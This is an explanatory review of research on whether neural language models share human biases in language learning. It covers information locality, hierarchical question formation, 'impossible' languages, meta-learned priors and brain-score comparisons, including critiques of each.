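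The next test used noun endings in Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian, Latin and Turkish. The Hungarian for "to the people" is *embereknek*, where *-ek* marks the plural and *-nek* means "to". Futrell and Hahn scrambled the letters 10,000 times, and separately shuffled the meanings among the existing forms 10,000 times. The real endings did better than most of the alternatives in every language. The result was weakest for Latin, where more than a tenth of the versions with shuffled meanings did better than the real one. Latin often expresses case and number in a single ending. Real pairs of adjectives and nouns in 12 languages also did better than most of their altered versions.

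Futrell and Hahn also tested whether the measure predicts which word orders are common. English speakers say "the three cute cats", while Spanish speakers put the adjective last, as in *los tres gatos lindos*. The four kinds of word can come in 24 orders. Orders with lower predictive information were more common across languages, with a correlation of −0.69. The measure gives the same result for an order and its mirror image, so there were only 12 points to compare, and it can't explain why languages would prefer "the three cute cats" to "cats cute three the". Futrell and Hahn also took the frequencies of the phrases from a German corpus, although speakers of other languages may talk about different things.

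Another open problem is why languages have long-distance links at all. In "Which letter did Mia say her brother had sent?", the listener has to connect "letter" with "sent" at the end of the sentence. Futrell and Hahn suspect that other pressures on language favour such constructions. They also leave open how languages came to have low predictive information. Speakers may prefer efficient phrases in conversation, or learners with limited memory may reshape what they hear.

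People's memory limits seem to have made language easier to predict. Futrell and Hahn suggest that next-word prediction works so well for language models because human language keeps useful information close to the words it helps predict.

### Networks with nothing to forget

A transformer has no obvious need for this help, because it can access the first word in its window (the stretch of text it processes at once) as directly as the last. It can compute how far apart two words are only because engineers add information about position. A recurrent network is more like a listener, because it carries only a limited summary forward and can lose information about early words.

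Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested whether both kinds of network nevertheless learn local languages better. They measured each language's m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the m − 1 symbols before it. This is the same idea as hₙ in Futrell and Hahn's formula. When m-local entropy is high, the next symbol is hard to predict from nearby symbols alone.

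The researchers began with English newspaper text and 123 reordered versions of it, each made by a reversible rule so that no information was lost. The 4-local entropy of a version accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well each kind of network learned it. But reordering English also damages its grammar, which could partly explain this result.

Someya and colleagues also built languages with no basis in English grammar. Each came from a randomly generated machine with 16, 24 or 32 states and an alphabet of 32, 48 or 64 symbols. From each state, the machine can move to several others, each with its own probability, and it writes one symbol with every move. It moves at random until it stops, and the symbols it has written form one string. The researchers built 25 machines for each of the nine combinations of state count and alphabet size, which gave them 225 languages. A recurrent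 network and a transformer each learned every language from 20,000 strings.

Because the researchers knew all the probabilities, they could calculate the error that even a perfect predictor would make and subtract it from each network's error. The remaining error tended to be larger in languages with higher m-local entropy. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for the recurrent network and from 0.29 to 0.86 for the transformer, depending on the size of the machine and on m. The recurrent network learned these languages better overall, and local entropy usually affected it less. If limited memory caused the preference for local languages, we would expect the recurrent network to show it more strongly.

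Someya and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, though each of their two experiments partly makes up for a weakness in the other. The reordered versions of English all contain the same total information, but their grammar is disrupted. The random languages have no grammar to disrupt, but some are more random than others, and a more random language may be harder to learn from 20,000 strings even after subtracting the unavoidable error.

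### Slower, or worse?

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, controlled distance more tightly. They built several independent streams of letters from three-letter patterns and combined them into two languages. The control language placed the streams one after another, while the other interleaved them one letter at a time. With three interleaved streams, the first, fourth and seventh letters came from the same stream, so any three neighbouring letters were independent of each other. Both languages contained the same letters and the same amount of information.

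GPT-2, the small transformer mentioned earlier, started with random weights and ended within 1% of the lowest possible error on all of these languages, even when nine streams took turns and every useful letter was at least nine places back. But it learned the mixed languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with the number of streams. For a while it did no better than guessing on them, which never happened with the controls.

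This suggests that distance slows GPT-2's learning without limiting what it can finally learn. McInnerney and colleagues offer a possible reason why earlier studies also found worse final results. Ordinary text has many more short links than long ones, so networks get more practice with the short ones, whereas all the links in each of their mixed languages had the same length. Each mixed language also supplied about 100 million letters of data, and a network that learns slowly may never catch up when data are scarce.

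They repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in gaps using the text on both sides. It learned the mixed languages about as quickly as the controls. The preference for local languages may therefore come from predicting strictly from left to right. However, DeBERTa also handles position differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Giving a transformer a worse memory

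If human languages suit a fading memory, a transformer with such a memory might learn them better. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained small transformers on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. In some of these models, earlier words had less influence the further back they were.

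When fading began immediately, the networks learned slightly worse and made spelling mistakes, because they were losing parts of the word they were writing. Thamma and Heilbron then let the networks keep the last three to seven words perfectly before fading began, as people briefly keep an exact trace of what they have just heard. These networks predicted text slightly better than networks with perfect memory. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, they scored 1.0 percentage point higher after training on 10 million words and 2.3 points higher after 100 million.

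So the transformers benefited from a preference for nearby words that they did not fully have at the start. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to be smaller for commercial models, which train on enough text to learn that most useful words are close by. They also found that although a more human-like memory made the forgetful networks better at language, it made them worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, and in that respect less like people.

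Networks also favour short links between words when they produce text. Mohammadi and colleagues took GPT-2 models trained only on scrambled English and trained them to turn scrambled sentences back into the originals. The restored sentences had shorter dependencies than the originals, which the researchers attribute to the network's design. But this training included up to 100,000 correct English sentences as answers, and the models could have learned from them that linked words are usually close together.

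### A shared bias or an easier task?

These results may mean that networks and people share an inductive bias towards information locality. Someya and colleagues favour this reading and suggest that the bias may arise because both process language one piece at a time. Futrell and Mahowald describe information locality as a soft bias that may help with many tasks besides language. On this reading, people and networks would tend to prefer similar word orders even if they had never encountered each other's languages.

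The other reading is that local sequences are easier for almost any predictor. For example, a program might only count which letter follows each context. With an alphabet of six letters, there are 36 contexts of two letters but about 10 million contexts of nine, so the program would see each short context many times and never see most of the long ones. A transformer can ignore the letters in between, but it still has to learn which earlier letter matters, and there are more candidates the further back it has to search. Neither needs anything like human memory to do better with local languages.

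DeBERTa is a problem for the strongest version of this second reading, because it predicts well but showed little or no preference for locality. The preference may be limited to predictors that work from left to right. GPT-2's success with links nine places long is a problem for the first reading, because those links span more items than people can usually hold in order, and GPT-2 needed only extra training to learn them. People and GPT-2 seem to favor locality for partly different reasons, because people forget, while GPT-2 takes longer to find distant patterns.

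On either reading, human data does not explain the preference itself, because the random machines and mixed streams contained no human language. At most, people influenced it indirectly by choosing network designs that worked well on human text. If networks and people truly share the bias, that supports the idea that they would reach similar solutions independently. If local sequences are simply easier to predict, the resemblance is real but is little evidence that networks and minds work alike.

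Human data still matter for the rest of the resemblance between networks and people. A network has to learn from text that English puts adjectives before nouns and Spanish usually puts them after. The text is also unusually easy to predict because people with limited memories shaped it. A network trained on it will produce sentences with short dependencies whether or not it has its own bias toward them, so short dependencies in a chatbot's writing are weak evidence that it shares the human bias.

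Researchers could get better evidence by teaching McInnerney and colleagues' mixed languages to people and comparing how quickly difficulty grows with distance for people and for networks. If people managed two or three streams but failed completely at six or seven, while networks only slowed down, then networks would share people's preference for local order but not the memory limit behind it. Researchers can also check whether networks that invent their own languages place related symbols together.

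## Grammar: is the human pattern in the data or in the network?

English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. They move the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will", "can" or "does") that goes with the main verb, so "The dog that can't swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" To find that auxiliary, they have to treat "the dog that can't swim" as a single phrase, however many words it contains. A learner who knew only short sentences might think the rule was to move the first auxiliary. That rule works for "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim", but it turns "The dog that can't swim will bark" into "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

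A hierarchical rule refers to phrases nested inside other phrases, while a positional rule refers to places in the string of words. Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that show which kind of rule English uses for questions, yet all of them settle on the hierarchical one. He concluded that people are born with a preference for hierarchical rules. Some critics reply that children do hear enough of these sentences, and others that a general preference for simplicity would lead to the same rule. Researchers can control everything a network reads, which is impossible with what a child hears.

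### Two rules that fit the same sentences

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks on a miniature English with a 75-word vocabulary. Each network received a statement followed by a marker that told it either to copy the statement or to turn it into a question. In training, the statements to be turned into questions fitted both the hierarchical and the positional rule, because any extra clause came after the main auxiliary, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly". Sentences with a clause on the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", appeared only as sentences to copy. The networks then had to turn sentences of this second kind into questions. A network that began the question with "do" had followed the hierarchical rule, and one that began with "don't" had followed the positional rule.

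McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of nine designs. One design failed to learn the basic task. Six of the other eight tended toward the positional rule. These included all three versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, which typically chose the main auxiliary at most 5% of the time. The remaining two designs tended toward the hierarchical rule, typically choosing the main auxiliary 78% and 64% of the time. Individual networks of the second design ranged from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples.

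Even those two designs had no general preference for hierarchy. In another task, the networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", because the zebra is swimming, but "yaks" is the nearest noun. Every recurrent design that learned this task almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only one network followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. The researchers had supplied the phrase structure of each sentence, and the network's connections matched it. This network scored 99% and 94%, but close to zero when they supplied the wrong structure. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network learning from text alone may need built-in grammatical structure.

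### Predicting the whole sentence

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, got a different result with the same question data. They suspected that the earlier result came from the training objective, which is what the network is scored on. McCoy and colleagues had scored their networks only on the answer, whereas a language model also has to predict each word of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with five different objectives, starting from random weights so that the networks had not been trained on any other text.

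Nearly all the networks mastered the kinds of sentence they had trained on. On the new questions, the networks trained as language models chose the correct auxiliary about 75% of the time, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Language modelling was also the only objective that gave good results on all five tasks in the study, which included passive sentences and German questions. The transformers did better in German than in English, perhaps because the German examples had more varied verb forms. Recurrent networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained as language models also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, so the earlier failure wasn't inherent to recurrent networks.

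Ahuja and colleagues found both rules inside the same transformer. Partway through training, when it formed 30% of the new questions correctly, they switched off some of its attention heads, the parts that connect each word with earlier ones. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off a different set left one that always followed the positional rule. They could still find both late in training, when the full network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. If the training data also included 10,000 questions that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the positional version never formed. So a network that has learned from ambiguous examples may contain both rules even when its answers mostly follow one.

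### Why the hierarchical rule can be simpler

A language model has to predict whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar can describe those more briefly, even though moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule. For example, a phrase such as "the zebra by the yaks" can be a subject or an object. A hierarchical grammar describes the phrase once and uses it in both places, whereas a strictly left-to-right grammar has to describe it again for each place.

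Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea with Bayes' rule, using the verb agreement task. They wrote several grammars for the same training sentences and gave grammars with fewer symbols and rules a higher prior probability. They then multiplied each grammar's prior by the probability that it would produce those sentences. The table gives the logarithms of these two probabilities, so they are added, and the grammar with the total closest to zero is the most probable. A sentence pattern is a sequence of word types, such as article, singular noun, verb.

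| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Left to right | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word type after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The memorised list fits the 120 patterns best but is far too long. The grammar that allows any order is very short but fits badly. The hierarchical grammar best balances length and fit, with 38 rules to the left-to-right grammar's 63. With only 12 patterns, describing phrases gains little, so the grammar that allows any order has the best balance. Consistent with this, transformers trained on 120 patterns made the verb agree with its real subject nearly every time, while those trained on 12 showed no preference for either rule.

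Two sets of sentences are little evidence for a theory, and Ahuja and colleagues describe the match as a correlation. But it suggests that the network may contribute a general bias towards compact descriptions, while the data make the hierarchical description the compact one, because Ahuja and colleagues generated them with a hierarchical grammar modelled on English. When they added examples that only the positional rule fitted, no hierarchical version formed inside the network. These experiments give no evidence that a transformer would find phrases in a language that had none.

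*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reports that several studies found that training on ordinary text gives networks a preference for hierarchical rules. Mueller and Linzen found that networks acquire this preference more readily when their training starts with the simpler language that adults use with children.

Futrell and Mahowald use the result of Ahuja and colleagues against critics who think that a system trained on strings of words can only learn facts about strings. They point out that people also receive language as a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that people know only about sounds. This is a good answer to the question of what networks can represent, but it doesn't explain where the hierarchy came from. To find that out, researchers have to change the language.

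### Change the language, keep the network

An impossible language is an invented language with rules that people are thought unable to acquire naturally. Researchers train one network on a real language and an identical network on an impossible version of it, using the same amount of text and the same training method. If the impossible version is learned just as easily, the network doesn't share whatever keeps people from speaking such languages. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it makes little sense to call people hardwired to learn some things unless they are also hardwired not to learn others.

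Many of these experiments, including the one by Someya and colleagues, reorder sentences by reversible rules, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on the original and the altered text. Any gap in a network's performance between the two must come from how the network learns or how much text it needs.

It is harder to be sure that a language is impossible for people. Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's area and the language instinct*, taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same words but depended on counting, such as putting a negation at a fixed place in the sentence. The volunteers learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased only as they learned the real rules. Adults seem able to learn an impossible rule as a kind of puzzle. No one knows whether a child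 could grow up speaking a language full of such rules. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, note that raising children on one would be deeply unethical, and that adults in such experiments are always influenced by the languages they already speak.

### Shuffled, reversed and hopping English

Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They made more than a dozen altered versions of BabyLM, a collection of English roughly the size of what a child encounters. On each version they trained five copies of the small GPT-2, each starting from different random weights. The table shows the main alterations,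 applied to "the cats chase a small mouse today".

| Alteration | Example | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | mouse the today a cats small chase | Hardest |
| One fixed random order for each sentence length | small today the mouse chase a cats | Next hardest |
| Fixed reordering within groups of three | chase the cats mouse a small today | Close to English |
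| Every other word first, then the rest | the chase small today cats a mouse | Close to English |
| Reversal after a marker R | the cats chase R today mouse small a | Slightly harder than its control |
| Reversal of the whole sentence | today mouse small a R chase cats the | A little harder again |
| Plural marker P four words after the verb | the cats chase a small mouse today P | Almost the same as its control |

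The controls were versions of English with the same extra markers but without the unnatural rule. In the last case, the control put P directly after "chase". Kallini and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity, the average error per piece of text converted into a number of choices. A network that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. They measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences at many points during training. English or its control had the lowest perplexity in every group.

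The differences for the marker rules were so small that Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers separately. They measured how much probability the network gave to a marker in the right place, and to the next word when the marker was missing. By both measures, GPT-2 learned the control rule best. It learned to count four tokens (the words and pieces of words it takes as input) better than four words. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns natural languages more easily because of information locality.

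They also examined how the networks applied the rules. To follow information about the subject through a network, they ran the network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now expected a plural marker. The information took the same route in all three versions, from the position of the subject to the position just before the marker, although the control network developed this route sooner.

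GPT-2 apparently processes a counting rule as it does grammar, whereas the brains of Musso and colleagues' volunteers seemed to handle counting rules differently from real grammar. The comparison is only suggestive, because scanning a brain and replacing a network's activity are very different measurements.

### Was the comparison fair?

Bowers and Mitchell draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. One was the partial reversal, which they had devised for an earlier study of recurrent networks. Only the shuffles of whole sentences were really difficult, and they don't think those results are evidence about human-like biases.

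They are clearly right about the random shuffle. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and it takes almost 22 bits to identify one. If each sentence has a new random order, no learner can predict it. The fixed shuffle can be learned, but it uses a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell describe this as learning many random languages at once, which would be harder than learning one, whatever the learner's biases.

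They also argue that every learning method must do badly on some data, so failures on impossible languages are no surprise. But they claim that success on even one such language falsifies language models as models of human learning. That claim goes too far, because the success counts against the models only if people can't acquire that language, and the volunteers in the brain study did learn counting rules. Full reversal is also a doubtful example of an impossible language, since it keeps the words of each phrase together. Kallini and colleagues themselves say that its syntax may look plausible, though it would disrupt other things, such as how pronouns refer back to earlier words.

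In a 2025 reply to Kallini and colleagues, Tim Hunter objects that they do not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases. Their control language puts the marker directly after the verb. That rule also depends only on position in the string, though over a shorter distance, so a network can learn it without learning anything about phrases. A better control would put the marker at the end of a phrase. In "They clean his bookshelf every Sunday morning", it would come after "bookshelf", where the object ends, while the counting rule would put it after "Sunday". The marker's distance from the verb would vary with the length of the object, so a network could not learn the rule from a preference for short distances alone. Kallini and Potts welcome Hunter's suggestions for such pairs of languages as the next thing to test.

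### Nine languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and on six altered versions of that text. In most cases, the network learned the real and altered languages at almost the same speed. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons. A fair coin tossed 54 times would give a result at least this far from an even split 89% of the time.

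The total combines very different results for the different alterations. Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder in eight of the nine cases. Reversing whole sentences and swapping the first and third words each made it harder in only two. The remaining three alterations together made it harder in 16 of 27 cases. Some changes to word order therefore seem to make a language harder for GPT-2 to learn, while others do not. Swapping two words at the start of a sentence is also too small a change to expect a large effect.

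Ziv and colleagues also asked whether all the real languages were easier than all the impossible ones, and they were far from it. Russian and Italian, along with all their altered versions, were harder than every version of the other seven languages. This is weaker evidence against a bias toward real languages than it looks, because languages differ in how many forms each word has, which affects how predictable the text is. A network could be biased against reversed sentences and still learn reversed Danish more easily than normal Russian.

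To explain why English came out so differently in the two studies, Ziv and colleagues mention differences in the texts, the training settings and the way text was divided into tokens. The tokens may matter a lot. Kallini and colleagues shuffled GPT-2's own tokens, which split "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so their shuffles scattered pieces of words across the sentence. Ziv and colleagues divided the text at spaces, which keeps words whole. Some of the difficulty in the earlier study may therefore have come from broken words. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have run each of their 81 models only once, since they report about 81 hours of computing time at about an hour each, whereas Kallini and colleagues had five runs of each model.

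Ziv and colleagues argue that such details should not make a real preference disappear. But if they can, the absence of a preference in one set-up does not show that networks have none. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports another small experiment, with a much larger effect than either study found. GPT-2's final error was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, again with only one run of each. Neither side can treat reversal as strong evidence until someone explains why it makes almost no difference in one laboratory and doubles the error in another.

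Two other studies of several languages haven't settled the matter. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, conclude that language models do favour real languages. Bowers and Mitchell object that, here too, the models learned several impossible languages easily and struggled mainly with the shuffles. Tianyang Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, studied word orders that are merely rare, and found that models had difficulty with some of them. The researchers admit that errors in constructing the altered texts could explain some or all of that difficulty.

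Kallini and Potts acknowledge that an earlier study by Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Roni Katzir, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), gives "a more mixed picture", and say that matches and mismatches between models and people are both valuable. They propose using both to redesign the networks, for instance by limiting their memory, and then testing them on the same languages. Futrell and Mahowald similarly regard the ability to learn unhuman patterns as a limitation of present models and a subject for research. Redesigning networks this way is sensible, but it changes the original claim, because if engineers adjust a network until it has difficulty with unhuman languages, that difficulty no longer shows that a general learner would share the human bias.

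### Giving a network a bias

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a network a suitable bias before training it on English. They started with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior gave higher probability to languages with shorter definitions.

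McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, or learning to learn. For each language, a program copied the network, trained the copy on a few strings and tested it on others. It then adjusted the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the network had starting weights from which it could quickly learn many languages of this kind. They used LSTMs because the method worked less well with transformers.

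An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a purely symbolic Bayesian program to do equally well on 56 previously unseen formal languages. The specially prepared network performed nearly as well as the Bayesian program and took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program sometimes needed a week.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The prepared network reached a perplexity of 19.67, only 0.4% lower than the ordinary network's 19.75. The advantage was larger with less training text. Small networks that received one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words, reached 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it. With the full text, the prepared network also handled repeated structures better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".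 This fits the idea of a bias, which should matter most where the data are consistent with more than one answer.

Critics doubt that the network had acquired the prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, prepared networks with collections of languages that favoured complicated rules over simple ones, and found the same benefits. Preparing a network with just one well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it with 5,000. They think the network acquires mechanisms, such as a counter, that it can reuse for new languages. In support of this, the benefits disappeared when they replaced the LSTMs with a type of recurrent network that has difficulty counting.

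In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) found that the prepared network did well partly because its training on each language was short. When they continued the training, its error on new strings rose, as it would if the network had begun to memorise its examples. They also tested it on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. But it failed on strings with more than 38 a's, and training on 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. A network that had learned the rule would have no such limit. Still, 38 is more than twice the number of a's in any of the 1,000 examples, so the network had done more than memorise them.

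Bowers also argues, in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, that the simulations do not show a network learning English rapidly. The 0.4% gain on the full text supports him. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models are much less impressive when they train on only as much language as a person receives. The preparation falls far short of closing this gap.

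McCoy and Griffiths showed that training on strings without a single human word can make a network somewhat better at English, but they drew their formal languages from mechanisms that linguists had modelled on human language. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching AI the rules of human language structure*, went further by first training language models on an artificial language full of nested phrases, agreement and long-distance links. After only 500 training steps on it, the models needed less text to learn a natural language and learned implausible languages, such as reversed ones, less readily. In both studies, the researchers built human knowledge of grammar into the artificial data, so the networks did not find the human pattern independently.

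### What easy and difficult grammars would mean

If networks learn a non-human grammar as readily as a human one, then they normally follow the human one because their training text does, as the human-data explanation says, and not because of their own biases. Ziv and colleagues found roughly this when they reversed whole sentences. The evidence on counting rules also supports the human-data explanation, though less clearly, because GPT-2 learned those rules but took longer.

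If networks have difficulty with a grammar unlike that of any human language, and not just because it is more complicated, they share at least part of the human bias. A network might then have learned the human pattern even if the data had also fitted other patterns. The best candidate for a shared bias is the preference for keeping related words together, which networks also show on data that contain no human language. This preference would explain why swapping neighbouring words hurt learning in eight of nine languages.

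A shared bias need not be strong, because iterated learning can turn a weak preference into a universal pattern. A language that is only slightly harder to learn might still disappear after enough generations. GPT-2's small disadvantage with counting rules could therefore be important, even though Bowers and Mitchell dismiss it. Ziv and colleagues suggest adding cultural transmission to such experiments. But transmission can only amplify a preference for the human pattern if learners already have one, and in their experiments the models usually preferred reversed sentences to normal ones.

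The hierarchical rule for questions falls between these cases. The training examples did not determine it, so the networks of Ahuja and colleagues must have contributed something. They seem to have contributed a preference for compact descriptions, but this led them to the hierarchical rule only when the rest of the language, which a chatbot gets from people, was varied and hierarchical.

All of this applies to networks that start from random weights. If a chatbot rejected an impossible language, the cause might be the text it was trained on. A better experiment would start with untrained networks and use pairs of invented languages like those Hunter proposes, one with rules about phrases and one with rules about counting. The two languages in each pair should need equally long descriptions, and their words should be equally predictable from nearby words. If networks needed the same number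 of sentences to learn each language, the preference for hierarchy in language models would have to come from their training text.

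## Comparing networks with brains: English, computer code and proteins

A brain score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same input. High brain scores are probably the best-known evidence that language models process language as people do. They are easy to misread, because a network can get a fairly high score without having learned anything.

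### From sentences to a score

Many of these studies use a dataset called Pereira2018, in which people read short passages one sentence at a time in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks oxygen in the blood as a sign of brain activity and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The dataset contains one number per voxel for each sentence.

A network then receives the same sentences, and researchers record the activity of one of its layers at the end of each. In the largest GPT-2, a layer has 1,600 units. For every voxel, the researchers look for weights that turn those 1,600 activities into the voxel's response:

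predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀a₁₆₀₀.

Here a₁ is the activity of the first unit, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Pereira2018 has only 627 sentences, so there are more weights than sentences, and some choice of weights would fit almost any set of responses, even random numbers. Researchers therefore fit the weights on most of the sentences, use those weights to predict the responses to the rest, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses.

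Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain could not predict them fully. To estimate how well any model could do, researchers typically predict one person's responses from everyone else's. The resulting estimate, called the noise ceiling, is a correlation of 0.32 for the Pereira2018 dataset. Dividing a network's correlation by the ceiling gives the corrected brain score, so a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes a score of 0.5. Even a perfect score of 1 on this dataset means a correlation of only 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in the responses (0.32²).

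The fitted weights also make the brain score more lenient than the distance-based measures of similarity. A network could score well as long as some weighted mixture of its units tracked each voxel's activity, even if most of the network's own activity concerned things the brain ignores.

### The first large comparisons

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, computed brain scores for 43 networks. Besides Pereira2018, they used Fedorenko2016, which comes from electrodes on the brains of patients reading sentences word by word, and Blank2014, which comes from people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, but 32% on Blank2014. Networks that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Skill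 at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not linked to higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

Their 43 networks were existing models that differed in size, design and training text all at once. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) instead trained their own networks, 36 versions of the transformer, on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saved each one about 100 times during training. They compared these networks with recordings of 102 Dutch speakers reading Dutch sentences. Each person had one session of fMRI and one of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity and tracks that activity much more closely in time than fMRI does.

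Again, networks that predicted words better had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. But the best fMRI scores came from networks that guessed 32% of upcoming words correctly, and the most accurate networks, at 46%, scored lower. Caucheteux and King therefore describe the convergence as partial. They also point out that it was not inevitable, since the best representations for predicting words could have been very different from the brain's.

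Every network learned from the same text in Dutch, the language of the people in the scanner. This was a good way to compare designs and amounts of training, but it can't show whether the text had to be in Dutch, or even in a human language.

### What an untrained network can predict

Networks with random weights score above zero. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, these networks reached a correlation of 0.019, about a third of the best trained result. Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-xl averaged 51% of the ceiling across their three datasets. They suggested that the transformer's design might already suit language because engineers had selected it for predicting text well.

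*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same three datasets and offers a much more mundane explanation. Schrimpf and colleagues had chosen their test sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the training set and the test set. Brain activity drifts slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so measurements taken close together tend to be alike. A network's representations can therefore help predict brain activity for the test sentences simply by being similar for neighbouring sentences.

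To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about the words. Its activity was similar for sentences close together in a passage and unrelated for sentences from different passages. With randomly chosen test sentences, this model did about as well as GPT2-xl or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-xl explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly everything in Blank2014.

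When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, their wordless model's score necessarily dropped to zero. GPT2-xl's score also fell but stayed clearly above zero. Its middle layers now matched the Pereira2018 recordings best, whereas under random splits its early and late layers had. Networks that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over those that use the text on both sides of a word. Networks that take account of context still beat methods that give each word a fixed vector, as earlier work had found.

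Hadidi and colleagues report that, even with better splits, a few simple features of the text, mainly the position of the words and the rate at which they arrive, predict brain responses almost as well as trained language models do. These features fully account for the scores of untrained networks. Hadidi and colleagues also stress that many studies in the field avoid the problems they describe.

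In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), including Schrimpf, reached a compatible conclusion by a different route. They used a stricter test that held out entire topics, which roughly halved the raw scores of trained networks on Pereira2018. Untrained networks lost even more, but still scored about half as high as trained ones. The team then tested which components of small untrained networks mattered. Networks that combined information from several words did better than those that used only the last word, and adding a fixed signal for each word's position helped further. A network can do both without having been trained on English.

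Some researchers want even stricter tests. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) required networks to beat several corrupted versions of their own activity, such as one with the timing shifted, and to pass further checks. None of the 146 comparisons passed. This standard may be too high for some recordings, because in one dataset, one person's brain activity failed a related check against another person's.

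### Networks trained on proteins

If a brain score reflects something a network learned from human language, a similar network trained on other sequences should score much lower. Proteins are a natural control. Biologists write these chains of amino acids as strings of letters, and a network can learn to fill in missing amino acids just as BERT fills in missing words.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared how well three protein-trained transformers and a set of text-trained ones matched six people's brain responses to 243 English sentences from the Pereira2018 dataset. No protein-trained network scored above 0.03, while the text-trained networks scored between 0.23 and 0.65. Parra concludes that the match with the brain is specific to networks trained on human language and does not come from the task of filling in gaps.

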